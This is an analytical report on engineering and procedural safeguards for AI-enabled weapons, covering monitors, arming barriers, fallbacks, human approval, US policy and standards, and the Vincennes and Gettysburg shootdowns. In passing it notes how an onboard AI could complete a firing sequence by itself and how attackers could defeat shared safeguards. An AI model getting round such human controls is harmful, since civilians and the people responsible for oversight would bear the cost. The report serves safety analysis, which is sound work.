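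Even if the trials were independent, fourteen successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 19%. The main support for the design is a mathematical proof, which holds as long as the model of the aircraft is accurate. The flights tested the design with a human pilot, although Singletary and colleagues also intend it for AI controllers. A monitor that doesn't depend on how the pilot chooses commands should work equally well with either, but an AI might fly into combinations of speed and attitude that a test pilot would not think to try.

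Blending can make an aircraft turn half as sharply as its pilot asked, but it is of little use for the decision to fire, because a launcher cannot partly release a missile. A monitor of the firing command can only allow, delay or block it.

### What a monitor cannot check

Auto GCAS can rely on a simple check because designers can define a collision with the ground exactly. Singletary and colleagues write a safety requirement as a function $h(x)$ of the system's state $x$, and $h(x)$ must never fall below zero. For an altitude floor of 500 metres, $h(x)$ is the altitude in metres minus 500, and the aircraft measures its altitude continuously.

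Nobody can write such a function for "this target is lawful". Whether a vehicle is a lawful target depends on who is using it and for what, who is nearby, and how the civilian harm from the attack would compare with its military advantage. None of this is part of the weapon's own state, and sensors can measure little of it directly.

A monitor can still check parts of an engagement, such as the limits on area, time and firing direction. It can also check a label against the laws of motion. If a classifier labels an object a sea-skimming missile while the radar shows it climbing through 3,000 metres, a few lines of verified code could catch the contradiction. The same code could not tell an army's truck from an aid agency's truck of the same make. The monitor would need its own classifier to do that, and engineers would find that classifier as difficult to verify as the one it was supposed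 to check.

It is also difficult to make a monitor independent of the system it checks. Leveson notes that a monitor usually needs access to the information it is checking and may corrupt that information, and that its designers may share the mistaken assumptions of those who built the rest of the system.

The word "guardrail" obscures the difference between these checks. Singletary and colleagues use it for limits with a mathematical guarantee, while chatbot developers use it for filters that block most harmful answers but not all. In *New white paper* (2024), the University of York announced a paper on guardrails and questioned whether the concept was too simple a way to think about controlling AI risks. The university looked to safety engineering for more specific controls, especially for general-purpose AI. The same doubt applies to weapons. Saying that a drone has guardrails means very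 little until its developers specify which quantity they limit, how the drone measures it, and what happens at the limit.

### Barriers outside the AI's control

Some safeguards prevent the weapon from arming or firing until certain deliberate actions have taken place, without assessing the target. A fuze sets off the warhead, and it can do so only once it is armed. Under design precept 4, AI should not be able to subvert the safety features for arming, and a fuze should not arm early even if all its electrical safety features fail. Designers should also cut off power to the firing circuits until somebody intends to fire. Otherwise a short circuit could launch a missile, or a defensive weapon could react to a false radar image.

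Leveson divides safeguards into passive ones, which protect by being present, and active ones, which must first detect a hazard. A mechanical block in a fuze is passive and works even if every computer on board has crashed, while a run-time monitor is active and depends on sensors, software and power. Leveson prefers passive safeguards where possible, but points out that they restrict the design more. She also warns that engineers who introduce computers may leave out the old equipment's physical interlocks, which a weapon may still need as protection against software errors.

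DoD asks for at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent a launch, release or arming by itself. The guide refers designers to military standards for fuzes and rocket-motor igniters, but gives no failure rates for them. A made-up rate shows why independence matters. If each feature failed once in 1,000 demands and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million demands. If one failure in ten had a cause that disabled both features, such as a fire or a shared power supply, both would fail about once in 10,000 demands, or 100 times as often.

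Firing the weapon should also require two different, validated messages in the right order, one to arm and one to fire, each resulting from a separate action by the controller. The two messages should not both originate aboard the launching vehicle, so that an AI there could not complete the sequence by itself. However, DoD's definition of a controller includes authorised software, so a program at a ground station could in principle send both messages under criteria that an operator set earlier. The rule protects well against accidental firing, but it guarantees human judgement at the time of the shot only if a person performs both actions.

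Nuclear weapons have the most elaborate arming barriers. Leveson lists three techniques: isolating critical elements, keeping them inoperable, and making them respond only to a unique signal that indicates human intent. The signal is so complex that an accident is very unlikely to produce it. For example, a random string of 24 zeros and ones has about one chance in 17 million of matching a given string. A unique signal protects against lightning, fire and damaged wiring, but not against a computer that stores the right string and sends it at the wrong time. A conventional weapon that used such a signal would have to keep the string where its AI could not access it.

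### Stopping a weapon after launch

Once a missile or an attack drone is on its way, the remaining options are to divert it, destroy it or make it harmless. Suppose a missile takes 20 seconds to reach its target. If the operator needs eight seconds to recognise a mistake and three to send the abort command, and the missile needs two to turn away, evidence of the mistake has to appear within the first seven seconds of flight. Leveson calls the moment after which recovery is no longer possible or likely a "point of no return". Designers can move it later by making the abort faster. However, DoD suggests that an abort switch should require two separate actions in a fixed order to prevent accidental use, and the second action slows the abort.

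After a failure, a weapon can self-destruct or self-deactivate, meaning it becomes unable to function, for instance because its battery runs down. DoD wants a weapon to alert the operator before it destroys itself, and self-destruction should cause no collateral damage and leave no unexploded ordnance. Operators should also be able to choose recovery points along the route, where a vehicle can land or destroy itself away from people.

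Self-destruction and self-deactivation can both fail, and the guide gives no failure rates for either. If 1% of self-destruct devices failed, 1,000 munitions that found no target would leave ten live ones on the ground. Self-deactivation is more passive, because a battery runs down without having to detect anything, but it leaves the explosive in place. A self-destruct device also adds a hazard, because it could do harm if triggered by mistake. Leveson cites the emergency destruct mechanism on a French weather balloon as an example. On an armed drone, such an accident could happen over a town or beside the ground crew.

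### Holding fire, manual control or a simpler mode

Leveson lists several states to which a failing system can fall back, including partial shutdown, a hold in which it does nothing except limit damage, and manual control. In an engagement, the main choices are to hold fire, to let a person take over, or to continue with simpler automatic rules. Let $p$ now be the share of contacts that are hostile, with $W$ and $M$ still the costs of a wrong and a missed engagement. If a fallback attacks a share $a$ of the harmless contacts and misses a share $b$ of the hostile ones, its expected cost per contact is

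$$(1-p)aW+pbM.$$

Take a ship under missile attack, where half the contacts are hostile and a missed engagement is four times as bad as a wrong one ($W=1$, $M=4$). Compare it with a drone over a busy road, where a tenth of the vehicles are hostile and a wrong engagement is 20 times as bad as a missed one ($W=20$, $M=1$). Assume that holding fire misses every threat, and that the simpler mode attacks 20% of harmless contacts and misses 10% of hostile ones. An operator attacks 1% of harmless contacts, responds too late to 60% of the threats to the ship, and has plenty of time over the road. The expected costs are then:

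| Fallback | Ship under attack | Drone over a road |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| Manual control | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| Simpler automatic mode | 0.3 | 3.6 |

The simpler mode is by far the best fallback for the ship, but by far the worst for the drone. For the drone over the road, holding fire is better than manual control, even with a careful operator. Manual control would be better only if the operator attacked fewer than about one in 180 harmless vehicles.

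The figures are invented, and the ranking can also change for a single ship. With the same costs and error rates, the simpler mode does less harm than holding fire only if more than about 5% of contacts are hostile. On a peacetime patrol the share would normally be far lower, so the ship should hold fire after a failure. Because DoD defines a safe state relative to the mode, the crew has to change the fallback setting when the mission changes. If they forget, the ship may fire on harmless aircraft in peacetime or fail to fire during an attack.

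A ship under attack needs a fail-operational design, one that can continue a necessary function after a failure, perhaps in reduced form. Systems need this when stopping would expose people to serious harm and nobody could take over in time. Leveson's example is an unstable aircraft that no pilot can fly by hand. Its analogue backup controller does less than the main one but keeps the aircraft in the air. An air-defence system could similarly fall back from a learned classifier to fixed rules on speed, height and direction.

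Navies already have experience with simpler automatic weapons. Hall (2017), an autonomy analyst on the US Joint Staff, notes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that US forces have for decades used defensive systems such as Phalanx, a short-range gun that protects ships. He adds that their record shows a need for safeguards against civilian casualties, firing on friendly forces and unintended escalation. A simple targeting rule is easier to verify than a neural network, but an airliner can meet its criteria by accident.

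The backup must also survive whatever disabled the main system. Fixed rules don't help if they rely on the failed radar, and a second copy of the same software will probably crash on the same input. A separate radar and separately written rules reduce this risk, but they add weight, maintenance and parts that can fail. Leveson warns that redundancy can add enough complexity to cause failures of its own.

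An opponent may also try to cause the failure. Hall points out that a cyber attack could disable critical functions or take control of an autonomous weapon. If a battery always holds fire when its data link fails, an attacker can disarm it by jamming the link. A fallback that works without the link reduces this danger. But if the battery always switches to a broad automatic mode, the attacker can make it fire at harmless aircraft. Limiting the backup mode to a short time and to objects heading directly for the defended site reduces that risk.

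Some tasks have no acceptable fallback. On a coast with heavy air traffic, holding fire might leave a city undefended against missiles, switching to a simpler mode might endanger airliners, and an operator might be too slow to help. DoD says a system's autonomy should be in proportion to its fail-safe and recovery mechanisms. The commander would therefore have to close the airspace to civilian flights, or keep a crew ready to decide each engagement and accept that some missiles may get through.

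## Human approval, training and other procedural safeguards

Procedural safeguards include keeping a crew ready to decide each engagement, legal review before a weapon enters service, crew training, standing orders, and records for investigators to read afterwards. Procedures add no weight to a weapon, and a commander can change them overnight, but a tired crew or a hurried ministry can also skip them.

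### Review before a weapon enters service

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. US forces carry out legal reviews under their own rules. Lawyers can judge a rifle largely by what it is designed to do, but for a weapon that relies on a learned classifier, they also need to know how often the classifier will be wrong where the force will use it. Its error rate can be several times higher in a city than over water.

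Autonomous weapons need additional approval in the United States. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, and a working group created in 2023 supports their reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, and the design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive replaced a 2012 version, and ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that its core did not change.

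The directive does not quantify "appropriate" human judgement or require a person to approve each shot. A commander who chooses the area, time and type of target before activating the weapon may already have exercised enough judgement. Breaking Defense quotes Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, as saying that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon and does not cover science and technology work.

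Autonomous systems that defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they do not target people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The 2012 version aimed to reduce "unintended engagements". According to FAS's *weapons autonomy*, it defined these as force that damages persons or objects that operators "did not intend to be the targets". That covers a missile that goes off course and hits a bus. It fits less well when an operator deliberately fires at a radar contact, mistaking it for a fighter, because the contact was the intended target.

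### Changes in 2025 and 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version by late November, so the 2023 text seems to be the latest public one.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI but also requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition covers weapons that a person can only stop as well as weapons that need a person's approval for each shot.

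The memorandum also requires that no company be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to disable or restrict an AI system that US forces depend on. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic, an AI developer, had asked for contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow every use the Pentagon considers lawful. A crew whose software could stop in the middle of an attack has good reason to want this rule, but the rule also removes a check from outside the chain of command.

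Doctrine is moving away from individual approval. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting publication that describes current systems as having a human in the loop who initiates actions, and future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, adds that the publication calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI but does not provide them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

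Hegseth shortened the reviews for weapons that shoot down drones. His memo of 28 September 2026 sets a ten-day target for legal reviews once the reviewers have the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use case unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must use test results that another service has already accepted, and can grant interim approval when tests suggest low or manageable risk. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The Pentagon issued a "corrected copy" in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

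Counting delay as a risk is reasonable, because a base without a working defence cannot stop drones. The safety of the rule against repeated reviews depends on what reviewers treat as the same use case. A gun that passed its tests in a desert may be moved to a harbour, where its classifier has to deal with different backgrounds and different civilian aircraft. If reviewers treat a new site or a retrained model as a material change, the rule reduces paperwork with little loss of safety. Otherwise, they will rely on old test results for conditions the tests did not cover.

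Congress has considered putting some limits into law. Senator Mark Kelly proposed a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*), and a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). In July, however, the Senate voted against opening debate on its version of the defence bill.

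### The UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the law of armed conflict applies to them as it does to any other weapon. States have discussed new rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

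The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate for a group of government experts to develop an instrument. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Before the conference, they had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status, according to the same outlet's *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

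Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed formal treaty negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Russia's objections to the procedure led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the UN framework. Such talks would avoid the veto, but the states that now object, which make many of the weapons, would probably stay out.

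The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people and those with unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people is easier to apply, because inspectors can examine what a weapon's designers meant it to attack. To apply the ban on unpredictable weapons, the experts would have to say how much unpredictability is too much and in which conditions a state must measure it. Still, the Pentagon could not waive a binding treaty protocol, whereas it can rewrite or waive its own directive.

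### Training and standing orders

Once a weapon is in service, its safety depends partly on who operates it. DoD's operational precept 5 restricts operation and maintenance to authorised, qualified and trained people, and the guide calls for training that covers the system's limits as well as its capabilities. Operators of a learned classifier therefore need practice with its actual mistakes. Retraining the model can quickly make their qualification outdated, because the new version may make different mistakes. An operator who learned to distrust the old version over cities may distrust the new one in the wrong places.

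The crew also works under rules of engagement, which state when it may use force, for example after a hostile act or a clear sign of hostile intent. Air-defence units receive a weapons-control order as well. Under "weapons free" they may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order.

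Suppose the software labels 80 of 100 contacts friendly, 5 hostile and 15 unknown. Under weapons free, the crew may fire at the 20 contacts not labelled friendly, but under weapons tight they may fire only at the 5 labelled hostile. A radio message changing the order from tight to free therefore quadruples the number of permitted targets without any change to the software. If the classifier has no reject option and must label every contact friendly or hostile, both orders permit the same shots, and weapons tight adds no protection.

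Under operational precept 4, crews should load or energise weapons as late as possible in the sequence. If a drone is armed for ten minutes of a ten-hour flight, a stray signal could release a weapon during only one-sixtieth of the flight. A ship's crew expecting missiles cannot wait that long, because arming would take up part of the time they have to respond.

### Approval or veto

The choice between approval, with a human in the loop, and a veto, with a human on the loop, matters most when the person does not respond, whether from overload, distraction or a broken link. Let $u$ be the share of proposed shots to which the operator fails to respond, $p$ the probability that a contact at which the software proposes to fire is hostile, and $W$ and $M$ the costs of a wrong and a missed engagement. The added cost per proposal is

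$$\text{approval: } u\,pM,\qquad \text{veto: } u\,(1-p)W.$$

Approval has a lower expected loss than a veto when $p<W/(W+M)$, the same threshold as for firing. With the same values of $W$ and $M$ as before, the threshold is 0.20 for the ship under attack and about 0.95 for the drone over a busy road. If nine in ten proposals are correct, a veto is therefore better for the ship and approval is better for the drone. A general move to AI that initiates actions under human monitoring would be right for some tasks and harmful in others, even if the software were equally accurate in all of them.

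The formula assumes that operators who do respond decide equally well in both arrangements. ARI, a US advocacy group, argues in a 2026 policy paper that they do not, because on-the-loop supervision turns into rubber-stamping when the machine works faster than people can think and people tend to trust it. Approval may have the same problem if an operator presses "yes" several hundred times a day.

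DoD's guide requires the "command entity" to be a human, who can authorise a person or software to control the weapon and can withdraw that authority. However, the command entity may be far from the engagement and may learn of a mistake only after the weapon has fired.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook something the machine did not report. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) studied both errors with students flying a simulated aircraft. One group had a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually right. These students missed about 41% of the events the computer failed to report, while students without a computer missed about 3%. Many also followed a wrong instruction from the computer even though their instruments correctly contradicted it.

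More recent experiments come closer to an engagement. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed participants a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. Participants then had to identify an unmarked image from memory and decide whether to attack it. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer. Although the robot disagreed at random, participants reversed their identification in more than half of the cases where it disagreed in the first experiment (135 participants) and in about two-thirds in the second (423 participants).

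Their first answers were right about 70% of the time. Suppose a weapon's software wrongly proposes to fire on 100 civilians and the operators behave like the participants in the second experiment. They would at first recognise about 70 of the civilians. If they then changed their answer to match the software's in two-thirds of those cases, they would stop only about 23 of the 100 shots. Real operators may overrule the software more often, because they have training and face consequences for killing civilians. But they may also overrule it less often if it has usually been right, because they would have better reasons to trust it.

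Training might help people judge when to rely on AI advice, though a small amount may not. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, and the study compared people with different levels of existing knowledge but did not train anyone. The results are still a reason to test crews after a short course before assuming it made them safer.

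### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. About seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation, and its findings distinguish fairly clearly between how the ship's equipment performed and how the crew used it.

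The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly. Its recorded data showed an aircraft climbing, flying at a normal speed for an airliner, and transmitting a civilian identification code. The investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed.

The crew nevertheless came to believe that the contact was an F-14 fighter. An operator briefly saw a military identification code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at the airport because he had left his interrogation equipment set to that range while the airliner flew on. After someone called the contact an F-14, crew members reported that it was descending and gaining speed, although their displays showed the opposite. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

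The display made the mistake harder to correct because the large screens in front of the captain did not show the contact's altitude. He would have had to find it on a smaller readout. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended improving the display in his endorsement of the report.

The crew also followed much of its procedure, including sending radio warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies, but received no reply. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and the investigation judged that he had acted prudently on the information he used. His approval did not protect the passengers, because he relied on his crew's reports, which were wrong. The crew would have done better to believe the computer's track, so automation bias does not explain the error well.

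### The Gettysburg

The USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18 but missed. Its crew had mistaken the returning jets for anti-ship missiles after an attack by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen.

In its investigation, released in December 2025, the US Navy reported problems with the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft and shares tracks between ships. The crew's displays therefore gave a less complete picture than the Vincennes had. The investigators still found the decision to fire wrong, given all the information available to the captain. He had a poor grasp of the situation, and the team in his combat information centre could not help him regain a clear one.

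They also blamed a lack of what the Navy calls forceful backup, in which subordinates speak up and persist when they think a superior is wrong. The cruiser had had too few opportunities to train with the carrier group, and the group lacked cohesion. A ship that seldom trains with a carrier's aircraft has little chance to learn what their return looks like on its radar. In both cases, a second person who checked the evidence independently could have helped, but a signature from someone who had heard the same reports would have added very little.

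### A minimum time to decide

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. The group argues that an operator with less time can only confirm the machine's choice, and that a legal minimum would make full autonomy an exception that somebody must justify.

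The obvious objection is that the delay could lead to deaths. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres in five seconds. If a ship's gun can hit it only in the last two kilometres, a five-second wait would leave less than two seconds for firing. ARI's exemption covers this case. On land, a drone may similarly have only a few seconds to hit a rocket launcher before the launcher fires at a town. Whether the exemption applies there would depend on whether the launcher counts as a defensive target.

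How much delay is worthwhile depends on what it achieves. Suppose the wait stops a share $c$ of wrong shots and lets a share $b$ of hostile contacts through. It reduces the expected cost when

$$(1-p)Wc>pMb.$$

For the ship, with half the contacts hostile and $M=4W$, $c$ must be more than four times $b$. If a five-second wait prevented 10% of wrong shots, it would be justified only if it let through less than 2.5% of the missiles. For the drone over a road, where a tenth of the vehicles are hostile and $W=20M$, $c$ need only exceed $b/180$.

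Nobody seems to have measured $c$ for a wait of five seconds, but there are reasons to expect it to be low. The captain of the Vincennes had about 44 times as long and still made a mistake. An officer who approves 100 proposed targets at five seconds each finishes in under nine minutes, which is too fast to check whether a family has moved into any of the buildings. The exemption also covers shipboard defence, where the crews of both cruisers made their mistakes. The five-second minimum would stop a machine from firing before anyone could react, but a useful minimum for planned strikes would probably be minutes per target, with a requirement to consult evidence that the software did not supply.

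CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, a rule that applies only when a machine fires could exclude such software, even if the person firing relies on it completely.

### Records and audit

Aegis had recorded its data, so the Fogarty investigation could establish that the airliner was climbing. Without the tapes, investigators would have had mainly the memories of a crew that sincerely believed it was descending. For a system that uses machine learning, the record should include the sensor data, the model's version and score, what the screen showed, and when the operator responded. If developers keep only the final label, they cannot tell later whether the model misclassified the image or the operator misread the screen.

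Auditors can also use such records before a fatal accident occurs. An operator who approves 99% of proposals in two seconds each may not be checking them, or the proposals may nearly all be correct. To tell the difference, instructors can insert known errors during exercises, as airport security services do when they add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. If operators catch 20 of 50 inserted errors, the estimated detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 55%. Instructors must disconnect the launchers first, because a false contact on a live system could cause a mistaken launch.

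The defence bill that the US House of Representatives passed in July 2026 would create a programme for reporting and correcting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. One ship's crew could then learn about a mistake that another crew caught in time. The programme would depend on crews reporting near misses, and an operator who expects punishment for a wrong approval has a reason not to report one that did no harm.

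## Combining the strategies and testing the combination

Approval, training and audit are the easiest of a weapon's safeguards to change. The main US military safety standard, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, ranks such measures last. Pentagon policy requires a programme's lead systems engineer to apply the standard's method (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*).

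### The order of precedence

Once engineers have identified a hazard, they consider five kinds of measure, which the standard lists in decreasing order of effectiveness:

1. eliminate the hazard by choosing another design or material;
2. alter the design so that an accident is less likely or less severe;
3. add engineered features or devices, such as an interlock, that interrupt the sequence leading to an accident;
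4. add devices that warn people;
5. use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

Inherently safe design ranks highest. A smaller warhead, which limits the damage from a wrong engagement, is a design alteration, and a safety reserve arguably is one too. Run-time monitors and arming barriers are engineered features. A reject option is a warning device when it refers a contact to the crew, and the crew's checks are procedures.

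Procedures come last because people have to carry them out correctly every time. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, a summary for people who buy US defence equipment, lists human error and staff turnover as their weaknesses. A mechanical stop on a gun works the same throughout a deployment, even when the crew changes. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, notes that the 2012 edition added "eliminated" as a probability level, and that training and warnings cannot move a hazard to that level.

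The standard also advises against relying on procedures alone to prevent catastrophic accidents, which include any that kill someone. A weapon should therefore not depend only on its operator to catch a classifier's mistakes.

The ranking is less helpful for ensuring that targets are lawful. On a busy road, no designer can eliminate the hazard of a wrong engagement, and no verified monitor can test for lawfulness. A person following a procedure may therefore be the best safeguard available, even though procedures rank last. The order is a sound guide to where engineers should look first, but a poor reason to choose a bad device over a good procedure.

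It also gives more weight to wrong engagements than to missed ones. The standard defines a mishap as unintentional death, injury or damage. Change 1, a September 2023 amendment, added a definition of civilian harm. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), the plan behind the amendment called for features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch and an adjustable explosive yield. A wrong engagement that kills civilians fits the new definition, but a missed engagement fits poorly because the enemy kills its victims on purpose. Engineers who follow the ranking will tend to reduce wrong engagements, and someone else has to count the threats that get through.

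### Severity, control and level of rigour

For hardware, engineers rate risk by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. A catastrophic accident counts as a medium risk even if its probability is below one in a million. For software, the standard replaces probability with the software's degree of control over the hardware, because a new program has no failure history from which to estimate probability. Severity and control together determine the level of rigour, meaning how much analysis and testing the software needs.

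The table shows the minimum work when the severity is catastrophic. The examples are illustrations and do not come from the standard.

| Control category | Example in an engagement | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Fires, and nobody can intervene in time | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
| Semi-autonomous | Starts the shot, but an independent mechanism has time to stop it | The same |
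| Redundant fault-tolerant | Proposes the shot, which a person must complete, with independent checks | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety tests |
| Influential | Informs the operator, who need not act to prevent an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
| No safety impact | Keeps an inventory of the ship's stores | None |

For example, a function that labels radar contacts as hostile has catastrophic severity in any role, because a wrong label could lead to deaths. Suppose that at first it only advises an officer, who also has the aircraft's identification reply, its flight plan and a radio, and who decides whether to fire. The function is then redundant fault-tolerant, provided the other sources are independent of it. It can't be classed as influential, which developers might prefer because they could then skip the design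 analysis. The influential category covers only "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for the two lower levels of severity.

Suppose engineers connect the function to the launcher, so that a hostile label starts the firing sequence. The function is then semi-autonomous if an independent mechanism has time to stop the shot, and autonomous otherwise. Both cases require the same work as the adviser, plus code analysis.

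For a neural network, that item adds little. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so an engineer could check every line without discovering that the network recognises tanks by the grass around them. Requirements analysis is similarly limited, because nobody has a complete specification of what a hostile contact looks like. The standard requires more work for software with more control, but that work is suited to programs that people write line by line.

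If developers skip the required work, the standard does not forbid the weapon, but the programme must record a high risk for the function that controls the launcher. Its manager then either pays for the missing work or seeks formal acceptance of the risk. A representative of the users must agree to that acceptance, but nobody in the procedure represents the civilians near the target.

A function's control category can change even if its code stays the same. The standard advises engineers to reassess old functions when they become part of a system of systems. A classifier approved for an advisory role needs reassessment when another team connects it to a launcher, and arguably also when officers begin to approve its labels without checking the other sources.

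### No revision for AI yet

MIL-STD-882E, issued in 2012 and amended in 2023, still seems to be the current edition. A Pentagon working group chartered in 2021 first considered replacing it. According to Hales, the group identified 31 outside standards as possible replacements, found only one worth a full evaluation, and rejected that one too. It then looked for gaps in MIL-STD-882E and found 62 (DeLuca and Vega, *MIL-STD-882E*, October 2024). A new edition, 882F, was to follow only if the group recommended it and a Pentagon council approved.

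The Pentagon does not appear to have issued 882F by late 2026. In June 2026, GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in a commercial standards catalogue, still listed Change 1 as the latest version. The document history in GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1996) showed nothing newer on 1 September, though a catalogue can lag behind.

Some AI-specific guidance exists outside the standard. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, describe an online course for engineers that draws on guidance about machine learning and level of rigour. Its lessons cover a criticality index for AI functions and the evidence that developers have completed AI-specific tasks. The course shows that the Pentagon is adapting the method, but training material does not bind a contractor as a standard in a contract does.

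The safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command has begun revising its criteria for software control and level of rigour to suit AI. Its briefing, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), describes current safety requirements as "likely not adapted" to AI. Mutuel's concerns include whether the training data cover the hazards, whether developers keep training and testing independent, and how far they may prune a network (remove parts of it). These questions address what determines a network's behaviour much more directly than a review of its code does.

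Even a revised standard may leave the choice of safeguards open. The current one, MIL-STD-882E, defines few specific measures for each level of risk, according to *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025). The paper proposes using it alongside ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles.

### How safeguards fail together

Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a civilian vehicle as a target. A reject option, a run-time monitor and an operator could each stop the system from firing. If each fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000.

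Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three. Let $p$ be the failure rate of each safeguard, $n$ the number of safeguards and $\beta$ the share of failures with a common cause. The chance that all of them fail is then approximately

$$P=\beta p+\bigl[(1-\beta)p\bigr]^n.$$

With $p=0.1$, $n=3$ and $\beta=0.1$, this is $0.01+0.09^3\approx 0.0107$, or roughly 1 in 90. The common cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of it. Past a certain point, engineers gain more by reducing the failures that safeguards share than by adding safeguards. Here, a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would improve the figure only to about 1 in 99, whereas halving the share of common failures would improve it to about 1 in 170.

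A shared sensor is one likely cause of safeguards failing together. If the radar system attaches one aircraft's identification reply to another aircraft's track, the classifier, the monitor and the operator all start with the wrong identity. Shared training data are another likely cause, because a detector of unfamiliar inputs that learned from the same images as the classifier may fail on the same inputs. The crew's shared understanding of the situation can also be wrong, as it was aboard the Vincennes.

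Safeguards can fail together even without a shared component, simply because some cases are hard for all of them. Assume that a tenth of the vehicles appear in thick fog, where each safeguard fails 55% of the time, and that each fails 5% of the time in clear air. The average failure rate is still one in ten. But the chance that all three fail is

$$0.1\times 0.55^3+0.9\times 0.05^3\approx 0.017,$$

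or about 1 in 60, although within each kind of weather the failures are independent.

The risk is higher against an opponent. The figure of 1 in 90 applies to accidents, in which the common cause occurs by chance, but an attacker who discovers that every safeguard depends on one radar can produce it at will.

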